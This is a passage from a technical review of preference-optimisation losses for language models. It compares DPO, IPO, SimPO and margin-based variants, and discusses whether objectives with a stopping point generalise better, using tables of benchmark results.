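Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each on UltraFeedback. They used a third of the data for ordinary fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of ten, followed by win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
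|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME scores 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than DPO on MT-Bench for all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO is ahead for Llama and SLIME for the other two, but all three differences are within the reported uncertainty. Qwen scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, so SLIME mainly recovered what fine-tuning had lost on that model. DPO and SimPO each used one setting for all three models, and SimPO's 0.7% on Gemma looks more like the result of a setting that didn't suit the model than a fair measure of the method.

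Afanasyev and Iov also removed parts of the objective one at a time on Gemma:

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.15 | 13.1% |
| Without the hard cut-off | 5.90 | 12.4% |
| Without the soft gate | 5.80 | 11.2% |
| Without protection for dispreferred words | 5.74 | 12.1% |
| Without the reward for the preferred response | 5.21 | 11.1% |

Removing the hard cut-off lowers SLIME's MT-Bench score the least, as would be expected if few pairs reach it. Even that drop of 0.25 may be noise, because changing the exponent in the word-protection term from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score by 0.49, and the scores for the five exponents tested rise and fall without a pattern. Removing the reward for the preferred response lowers the score the most, to 5.21, which is close to DPO's 5.15 even though the cut-off and the gate are still in place.

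## Should every pair have the same target gap?

IPO, the hinge loss and label smoothing each set the same target gap for all pairs. Many newer methods give each pair its own margin, but most put it inside the logistic loss, where it doesn't stop the gap from widening.

SimPO's loss, −log σ(m − γ), is a well-known example. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO with an offset (ODPO) in the same form.

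SimPO uses one margin γ for all pairs, while ODPO takes each pair's γ from a reward model, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. The push is σ(γ − m), so subtracting a margin makes it stronger at every gap:

| Reward gap m | Push without a margin | Push with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
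| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A margin of 1 multiplies the push on pairs with wide gaps by nearly e ≈ 2.7. In the single-pair calculation, the same amount of training that produces a gap of 2 with DPO produces a gap of 2.8 with this loss.

If raters disagree, the optimal gap is finite, but adding a margin makes it larger. Suppose 80% of raters choose the first response and every recorded choice carries a margin of 1. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of m = 2.15, which overstates the preference as 90%. Without the margin, the loss is lowest at m = 1.39.

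Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that if both scores carry random noise of the kind that produces the Bradley-Terry model, σ(m − γ) is the probability that the first response's noisy score exceeds the second's by more than γ. Training maximizes this probability, which stays below 1 for any finite gap.

### Two pairs, one target

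Suppose that 55% of raters choose the preferred response in one pair and 95% do in another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the matching gaps are log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 and log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, or log-ratio gaps of 2 and 29 at β = 0.1. Any single target is therefore wrong for at least one of the pairs. IPO's target of ½ matches a pair on which 62% of raters agree, the hinge's target of 1 matches 73% agreement, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 matches 90%.

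With one recorded choice each, the two pairs look the same in the data, so whatever distinguishes them has to come from somewhere else.

### Ratings as soft targets

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, get the strength of a preference from ratings. Their method, MMPO, replaces the recorded preference, which DPO treats as a probability of 1, with

σ(s·d),

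where d is the difference in quality between the two responses and s is a scaling constant. The push is then σ(s·d) − σ(m), which reaches zero at m = s·d. This is label smoothing with a different ε for each pair. A pair with equal ratings has a target gap of zero.

For UltraFeedback, the ratings are GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10. For SHP, a set of human preferences over Reddit answers, Kim and colleagues used each answer's net votes. They chose s by accuracy on validation data. One value of s can match both worked pairs only if one pair's quality difference is about 15 times the other's, but whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 allow it to be at most 9 times as large. Soft targets can therefore rank preferences by strength and still get the strengths wrong.

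The table gives scores out of ten on MT-Bench.

| Model and preference data | Fine-tuning only | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On Gemma 7B with UltraFeedback, the methods with a common target did worse than DPO, which scored 7.40. IPO scored 6.50, and label smoothing scored 7.12 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Differences of this size call for caution, because DPO's own score fell to 6.93 when Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal ratings. Either those ties were very useful for training, or two runs can differ by almost half a point by chance. MMPO's lead of 0.13 on UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence, but its lead of 0.74 on SHP is harder to dismiss.

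Kim and colleagues also tracked the reward gap on validation pairs over three epochs. Under DPO, the gap rose sharply in the third epoch as the MT-Bench score fell. Under MMPO, the gap stayed moderate and the score rose.

The same soft targets also work for separate reward models. Kim and colleagues had reward models pick the best of n sampled answers. With ordinary reward models, the quality of the chosen answers peaked at n = 64, and for the 2B model it fell slightly by n = 256. With MMPO's reward models, quality kept improving, which suggests that their highest scores were less often mistakes.

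### A reward model's scores as targets

A reward model can supply the targets when nobody has rated the responses. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model with the loss

(Δ − m)², where Δ = r(a) − r(b) is the reward model's gap.

The push is 2(Δ − m), so training widens the gap when it is below Δ and narrows it when it is above. If the reward is 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every other, the loss becomes IPO with a target of 1. The loss doesn't use the recorded preference, so it also works on pairs that nobody has compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same optimum as RLHF with the same reward model.

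The optimum is finite because Δ is finite, but Δ comes from a model trained with the logistic loss, which has no finite optimum on pairs with one label. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, about six passes over 30,000 pairs. With distillation, developers therefore have to decide when to stop training the reward model rather than the language model. They can regularise the reward model or stop its training early without restricting the language model's training.

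Fisch and colleagues tested what happens when the comparisons have a length bias. They relabelled all the pairs using a reward model trained on human judgements of summaries, which they later used as the judge. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set and measured how far its average reward rose above that of the fine-tuned starting model.

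When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, every version of distillation did significantly better than both DPO and IPO. When it won in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best, and significantly better than both. These comparisons leave out the 60% setting, which is almost exactly the natural rate. The results fit the summary by Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues in the journal version (2025) that distillation performs about as well as the earlier methods on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

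Another of their methods helps separate the effect of having a stopping point from the effect of varying that point between pairs. It adds to DPO a penalty for lowering the probability of responses that the reference model would write. In a simplified analysis, this penalty gives every pair the same finite target, as IPO does. The method did not improve on distillation. IPO also has a finite target, so having a stopping point doesn't by itself explain distillation's advantage.

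The best results on data that favoured short summaries came from a set of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. Training matched the language model to whichever of the five it fitted best, which was often one with the opposite bias to the data, so much of the gain came from correcting the bias rather than from finite targets. The setting also suits distillation because the labels came from a reward model, and another reward model can imitate those more easily than human labels.

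### Weighting pairs by their difficulty

*Margin Adaptive DPO* criticises IPO's uniform target as too conservative on informative pairs. Of the two worked pairs, IPO would widen the first from a warranted 0.2 to 0.5 and hold the second at 0.5 when 2.9 is warranted. The paper's own method, MADPO, trains a reward model and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

σ(cΔ)/σ(Δ),

where c is above 1 when the reward model's gap Δ is small and below 1 when it is large.

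A positive weight changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so a pair with one recorded preference still has no finite optimal gap. The paper derives a finite optimum by averaging over many labels. If the reward model is right, a share σ(Δ) of labels agree with it and a share σ(−Δ) disagree. The weights turn these shares into σ(cΔ) and σ(−cΔ), which balance at m = cΔ. MADPO thus deliberately exaggerates narrow preferences. With c = 4, the target gap for the 55% pair is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% preference.

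When applied to single labels, the weights partly filter out those that contradict the reward model. At c = 4, a label that agrees with a reward model gap of 1 gets a weight of 1.34, while a label that contradicts it gets 0.07. The "amplification" of narrow pairs is therefore largely a down-weighting of contradicting labels.

For wide pairs, MADPO dampens the target gap less than the formula m = cΔ implies. To keep gradients from exploding, it sets the weight to 1 whenever a label contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold. The opposing pulls from labels that agree and disagree with the reward model then balance at a gap of log[σ(cΔ)/σ(−Δ)], which is never more than about 0.7 below Δ. For Δ = 8, c = 0.25 and a threshold of 7, the target is 7.9 instead of the 2 given by the formula.

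The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the TL;DR summaries, with a language model as judge. The measure was the net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses. MADPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 points and DPO by 31 to 35, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points. Two partial versions, compared with the untrained Qwen model, show where the gain came from:

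| Method | Net win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42% to 45% |
| Dampening of wide pairs only | 48% to 52% |
| Amplification of narrow pairs only | 80% to 83% |

Most of the gain came from pushing harder on narrow gaps, with a little more from restraining wide ones. The full method, which did both, beat the version that only pushed harder on narrow gaps by 5.2 points when the model always wrote its most probable next word, but the two were about level at the higher temperatures.

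### Margins from the model's own gap

Sun and colleagues' γ-PO needs neither ratings nor a reward model during training. It sets each pair's target margin, γ, from the model's current reward gap for that pair. Pairs with wider gaps get larger margins, and a penalty keeps the margins from drifting far apart. Training with γ-PO took less than 1% longer on average. AMaPO, another recent method, ties the margin to the model's ranking errors.

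γ-PO puts the margin inside the logistic loss, so it has no finite optimum. Compared with a fixed margin, it shifts training towards pairs that the model has already learned. Suppose the typical margin is 1, and γ-PO gives a pair at m = 3 a margin of 1.2 and a pair at m = 0 a margin of 0.8. The push on the first pair is 0.14, up from 0.12 with a fixed margin of 1, and the push on the second is 0.69, down from 0.73.

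Sun and colleagues justify this by treating narrow gaps as a sign of ambiguous preferences and possibly wrong labels. A narrow gap can also mean that the model hasn't learned the pair yet. At the start of DPO all gaps are zero, so the 55% pair and the 95% pair would get the same margin.

They also derive an approximate equivalence between their margins and label smoothing, but it matches only the values of the two losses, not their slopes. On a correctly ordered pair, a larger margin raises both the loss and the push to widen the gap. Smoothing also raises the loss, but it weakens the push and, unlike a margin, creates a gap at which the push stops.

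The method still did well on benchmarks. Sun and colleagues averaged two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding γ-PO raised the average by 2.1 to 5.8 points over SimPO alone and by 1.1 to 6.2 points over DPO alone. They then flipped some of the labels at random for the Mistral model. The lead over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If the method worked by discounting wrong labels, one would expect its lead to grow as more labels were flipped.

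### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues have people or models compare the strength of preferences instead of rating it with a number. An annotator sees two comparisons, such as A over B and C over D, and picks the stronger preference. If the first is stronger, the gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current gap, limited to a fixed range, as the margin γ for the stronger pair, and treats this margin as a constant when computing the gradient.

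This loss has no finite optimum either. Suppose an annotator judges the 95% pair stronger than the 55% pair, and both pairs have reached their matching gaps. The push on the 95% pair is then 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 it would get without a margin. The 55% pair gets a push only from judgements in which it is the stronger pair.

How often a pair gets trained therefore depends on how the developers choose the judgements. With random sampling, strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two, so they get more training. With what Chittepu and colleagues call iterative sampling, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one. They compared both with other uses of margins in DPO, training Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with six seeds per method:

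| Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no margin | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from rating difference | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

(Ranking accuracy uses the implicit reward on held-out pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for length.)

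Varying the margin with the strength of the preference gives a win rate over DPO 2.9 to 7.5 points higher than using a margin of 1 for every pair. None of these losses stops widening the gap once it reaches the margin, so varying the margin can help even without stopping. These win rates come from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so they favour methods that learn from UltraFeedback's ratings. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are smaller, and only the one for random sampling is clearly larger than the uncertainty.

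Iterative sampling gave by far the best ranking accuracy but a lower win rate than random sampling. Its extra correct rankings were mostly on weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfits to noisy weak preferences. That can't be overfitting in the usual sense, because accuracy improved on held-out pairs, but ranking more weak preferences correctly evidently did little to improve the text the model wrote.

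In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini made the judgements on a sample of 5,000 preferences. DPO-PoP with random sampling again won 62% of matchups with DPO, compared with 57% for margins based on rating differences.

### Adding a scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues take the margin from annotators' ratings of how strong their preference is, on the grounds that people can often give more than a bare choice. They add a second quantity, a scale q for each prompt, because preferences may be noisier on some prompts than on others. One form of their loss is

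−log σ((m − γ)/q).

The push on m is σ((γ − m)/q)/q. It never reaches zero, and Khorasani and colleagues describe their margins as soft penalties. But the push fades faster beyond the margin when q is smaller. When m exceeds γ by 3, the push is 0.09 for q = 2, 0.05 for q = 1 and 0.005 for q = ½. A small q therefore makes the loss behave much like a hinge with its corner at γ.

A single comparison can't determine q, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only one pair of responses. They therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's reward gaps on the prompts it wasn't trained on. They then train a small network to predict a value of q between ½ and 2 from features of the prompt. They caution that q may reflect the auxiliary models' errors as well as noise in people's preferences.

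They also reran several earlier methods on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with strength ratings. A reward model compared each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| γ-PO added to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| Margin from strength rating, q = 1 | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margin from strength rating, learned q | 55.9% | 55.8% |
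| The same, with gaps measured per word | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The uncertainty is about 3.4 points either way. MMPO is the only method in this table whose loss has a finite optimum for each pair, and it did worse than DPO on the 8B model. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' results. Khorasani and colleagues used one seed and did not fully retune the earlier methods, so the scaling constant s may have been wrong for this dataset. They also trained for only 150 updates. A soft target weakens the gradient from the start, which can hurt more than it helps in a short run.

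Much of the best method's advantage comes from measuring gaps per word. The learned scale seems to matter too. When q was fixed at 1, the per-word version's win rate for the 8B model fell from 65.3% to 56.6%. On AlpacaEval, with a different judge, the length-corrected win rate was 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% without it and 16.4% for DPO.

### What the extra information costs

All of these methods except γ-PO need graded labels, judgements about pairs of comparisons, or another model's scores. A wrong target for one pair can do more harm than a crude target shared by all pairs. For example, if a reward model assigns a gap of 2.9 to the 55% pair, distillation trains the language model towards 2.9, whereas IPO would have stopped at 0.5.

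Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent ratings. Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger avoids the numerical scale, but they have to read four responses instead of two. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating preference strength without an annotator, from how similar the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, similar responses tended to have closer ratings, but with a lot of scatter.

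Even a perfect rating may measure the wrong thing, because a rating difference describes how much better a response is, while the Bradley-Terry gap depends on how many people prefer it. If two answers differ only by a typo, nearly everyone would choose the one without it, so the Bradley-Terry gap is wide even though the improvement is slight. A target based on ratings would keep that gap narrow. This may be better for a language model, because correcting a typo hardly justifies a large change in what the model writes, but the target would no longer estimate the share of people who prefer the response.

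## Do objectives that stop generalise better?

A target gap limits how far training separates the responses in the data, but this doesn't guarantee better answers to new prompts. Direct comparisons give mixed results. IPO holds up better than DPO in long runs on summarisation, but DPO mostly beats IPO on chat benchmarks. When many labels are wrong, a loss that never stops widening the gap has done best.

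### Three losses over one epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and the hinge loss on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each loss. They fine-tuned the models on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones in the dataset.

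All three losses over-optimised. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates roughly follow

d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. This formula comes from earlier work on RLHF. It peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data support a hump but not this particular shape.

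With small values of β, most runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate took the first 150 to reach its full value. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

Models trained with IPO degraded less than those trained with DPO or the hinge loss, which performed much like each other. At the same β, the IPO models generally stayed closer to the reference model, and the 6.9B one showed little or no over-optimisation. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately under all three losses. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall shape of the curves is more reliable than the difference between any two runs.

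The hinge result shows that having a stopping point isn't enough. In these experiments the hinge loss and IPO had the same target, βh = 1, but only IPO makes smaller updates as a pair nears the target and pulls back pairs that updates for other pairs have pushed past it. At β = 0.01 the target is h = 100, so many pairs may also never have reached it. Either effect could make the hinge loss behave like DPO, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't report how many pairs were past the target.

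### Ranking new pairs and writing better text

A model can generalise by ordering new pairs correctly, by writing better answers to new prompts, or both. Rafailov and colleagues found that the two were almost unrelated. Under DPO and the hinge loss, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy barely predicted the win rate. Under IPO, the two had a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better than ranking accuracy did.

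They attribute this to how little the data constrain the model. As the earlier example with three responses showed for IPO, many different models have the same loss, including some that mostly write responses nobody has judged.

To test whether training leads to such models, they used a toy problem in which a small recurrent network makes a sequence of three-way choices. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though the results varied a lot between runs. They chose the extreme case of a single comparison to make the effect visible.

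This explains why a stopping point doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but not why IPO suffers less from it. All three losses depend only on h, so they leave the same freedom. IPO may do better just because it moves the model less, which leaves less room for the unjudged responses to change.

Keeping a model close to its reference may also have a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward under DPO better in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies more on simple features such as length. An explicit correction for length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

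### The argument from curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss. A low loss is useful only if it means the model is close to the best one, and how close depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the curvature is c, a gap that is wrong by δ adds about cδ²/2 to the loss. So if a model's average loss is within ε of the minimum, the mean squared error in its gaps is at most about 2ε/c. They use this to bound the KL divergence between the best model and the trained one, and the bound gets worse as c shrinks.

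The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss, σ(m)σ(−m), falls as the gap m grows, from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.0003 at m = 8. Suppose enough people have judged a pair that the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 4. The loss is then within 0.01 of its minimum for any gap between about 3.1 and 5.3. The squared loss (m − 1)² is within 0.01 of its minimum only when the gap is within 0.1 of the best value.

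For a pair with one recorded preference, the hinge loss is zero at any gap above 1, so it has no curvature beyond that target. This is consistent with the Pythia experiments, where the hinge loss had none of IPO's advantage, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the hinge loss.

The bound relies on two strong assumptions, that some model in the class gives every pair its best gap and that the data cover the responses the best model would write. The loss also defines what counts as "best". The squared loss assumes that the chance of preferring a response rises linearly with its reward advantage. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model, so training with the squared loss may bring a model closer to a worse target.

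For their experiment they trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the same kind of summaries, trying β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the results with the starting model's summaries for quality and conciseness. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate and reached their peak after about 2,000 steps. The summaries then collapsed under the logistic loss but stayed good under the squared loss. The gaps at the end of training were very different:

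| Loss | Average log-ratio gap h | Curvature at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), β = 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO), β = 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

(The curvature is with respect to m = βh. At β = 0.5 the squared loss aims at h = 2, so the average of 4.7 may be of absolute values or come from a run with a smaller β.)

At h = 73.2, the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of 0.999. Under the logistic loss, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell sharply, which Agarwal and colleagues suspect caused the collapse. Under the squared loss, both fell only mildly.

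The two values of β aren't comparable. By the earlier matching rule, DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like this form of IPO at β = 0.05, so the squared loss in the table held the model ten times as tightly. But the squared loss results didn't differ significantly between the three values of β, including 0.1, where the target is only h = 10, so its stability doesn't seem to depend on a favourable choice of β.

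The experiment is better evidence that stopping at a margin makes training more stable than that it improves summary quality at the peak. Stopping the logistic run at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse, but choosing that point would have required measuring summary quality during training, because the training loss keeps falling as the summaries get worse.

Dropping the reference model, so that the losses used the model's own log-probabilities, made the squared loss perform slightly but consistently worse. It didn't prevent the collapse under the logistic loss.

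### Chat benchmarks favour DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found the reverse order in *SimPO*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two versions. The "base" versions had only been fine-tuned on open chat data before they were trained on UltraFeedback's pairs. The "instruct" versions were finished chat models. Each of these wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst as a pair.

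The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | Hinge (SLiC-HF) | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| Mistral instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 26.9% | 44.7% |

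Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) report the same numbers for these methods in *AMaPO*, although they say they tuned every baseline themselves. Their table also lists 3.3 as the fine-tuned Llama base model's MT-Bench score, but in the SimPO table 3.3 is that model's win rate on a different benchmark, Arena-Hard. The two tables almost certainly contain the same set of measurements, so the *AMaPO* table shouldn't count as a replication.

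DPO beats IPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points for all four models. The standard error of each win rate is at most 1.8 points, and four differences in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. Kim and colleagues also found DPO ahead of IPO on Gemma 7B. But the lead depends on the benchmark. For the Mistral instruct model, DPO scores 16.3% and IPO 16.2% on Arena-Hard, and IPO is ahead by 0.1 on MT-Bench.

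The hinge results don't isolate the effect of stopping, because Meng and colleagues used the original SLiC-HF, which also differs from DPO in having a supervised term and no reference model. DPO's lead of 13.4 points on the Llama instruct model could come from either of these differences or from the hinge loss.

Their experiments include a closer match for the hinge loss. CPO also works without a reference model and adds the same kind of supervised term, but uses the logistic loss. The length-corrected win rates are:

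| Starting model | Hinge (SLiC-HF) | Logistic (CPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Mistral instruct | 24.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 base | 12.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 26.9% | 28.9% |

The hinge loss is ahead for three models and behind for one, never by more than 2 points. With the other ingredients held nearly fixed, stopping at a margin made little difference.

SimPO, whose loss also has no stopping point, has the highest win rate for every model. It scores responses by their average log-probability per word, and Meng and colleagues found that removing this averaging made answers longer but worse. Raising SimPO's margin γ improved the answers at first, then made them worse. On these benchmarks, how a method scores a response seems to matter more than whether its loss has a stopping point.

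### When many labels are wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues' results with robust DPO, whose loss never stops widening the gap between responses, contradict the idea that a stopping point helps most when labels are unreliable. One might expect it to help most there because it limits how far a wrong label can move the model.

If annotators flip each label with probability ε, robust DPO uses the loss

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

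Label smoothing has a minus sign before the second term, so it penalises a wide gap, whereas robust DPO rewards one. Differentiating gives the push

[(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.4 the extra term is 2, so the push on every pair is at least four times DPO's starting push of 0.5, even when the pair is already in the right order. With 60% of labels right and 40% flipped, the average push is

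0.6(σ(−m) + 2) − 0.4(σ(m) + 2) = σ(−m),

which is the ordinary DPO push on a correct label. The noise cancels on average, at the price of much larger variation between pairs. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

They tested this by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The same classifier scored the trained models' reviews, and the maximum score was 1.

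The second column below gives the gap at which each loss stops widening it, on average, if 40% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong. These values aren't from their experiment.

| Loss | Average stopping gap m | Score after 200 steps | Score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | none | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hinge, target 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IPO, target ½ | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
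| Smoothed, ε = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

After 200 steps, the scores are in the same order as the gaps. Wrong labels already shrink the best gap under DPO, because they act like dissenting votes. Smoothing adds imaginary dissent to the real dissent, which leaves almost nothing to learn. (DPO's score fell to 0.72 at 400 steps before recovering, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.)

The test also favours methods that change the model a lot. The classifier that defined the true preferences also scored the outputs, and it measures only sentiment. A model would not have lost points for writing repetitive but cheerful reviews, so most kinds of over-optimisation would not have shown up.

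The second test is less open to this objection. It used dialogues from HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, and measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, relative to the fine-tuned starting model. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large, at 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 stops only at m = 2.2, so even a distant stopping point gave a smaller improvement than having no stopping point.

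### Does stopping help a reward model?

In theory, the answer should be the same for reward models as for direct training. Tang and colleagues prove that training the language model directly with a loss has the same optimum as training a reward model with that loss and then running RLHF. This holds for the hinge, squared and logistic losses, provided each has a minimum.

The equivalence concerns only the optimum, and the two routes can give different results in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, then used each one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

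| Loss | Direct training | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made direct training worse but improved training with a reward model. The improvement agrees with Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that softened labels kept reward models from overfitting. The robust loss still did better than smoothing with both methods, so removing the bias from flipped labels mattered more than limiting the gap. These results come from one narrow task and don't show how a reward model trained with the hinge loss would do on ordinary chat data.

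### Why the results conflict

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that much of the disagreement comes from tuning. They trained summarisation models with six losses, including DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, over a wide range of β. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and they evaluated it every 2,000 steps using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge.

When results were pooled across all values of β and all stages of training, the curves of win rate against KL divergence looked much the same for every loss. Each rose to a similar peak at a similar distance from the reference model and then fell. But the squared loss and its truncated version peaked at about β = 1, while the others mostly peaked at larger values, around 10. For DPO, though, a β of about 1 gave the best overall performance across training. A comparison that uses the same β for every loss can therefore favour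 some of them.

The best β also changed with the setup. In a second experiment on summarisation, a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, and all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1. Their best results were again about equal. A β that worked in one experiment is a poor guide to the next, even for the same loss and task. Studies that try only three values, as Agarwal and colleagues did, may miss the best one.

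How long training lasts matters as much. Tang and colleagues' pooled curves show what each loss can achieve with the right β and stopping time, while Agarwal and colleagues' curves show what happens if training continues past that time. DPO can therefore match IPO in the first comparison and collapse in the second without contradiction. The practical benefit of IPO would then be a wider range of acceptable stopping times, which is most useful to a developer who lacks the resources to evaluate quality throughout training.

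Tuning doesn't obviously explain why IPO does worse on chat benchmarks, where Tang and colleagues' results would suggest a tie. Response length may contribute, because IPO sets the same target for the total log-ratio gap however long the responses are. A target of h = 10 allows an average change of 0.25 per word on a 40-word summary, but only 0.025 per word on a 400-word answer. A smaller β would raise the target for long answers, but also loosen it for short ones in the same dataset. SimPO's per-word score avoids this problem, and its high win rates are at least consistent with this explanation.

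The labels also differ. The summarisation data contain human judgements of individual pairs, many of them probably close calls. In the chat experiments with instruct models, each pair consists of the best and worst of five responses. These preferences are likely to be clearer, so a wide gap does less harm. Choosing the best and worst also breaks the independence that IPO's derivation requires.

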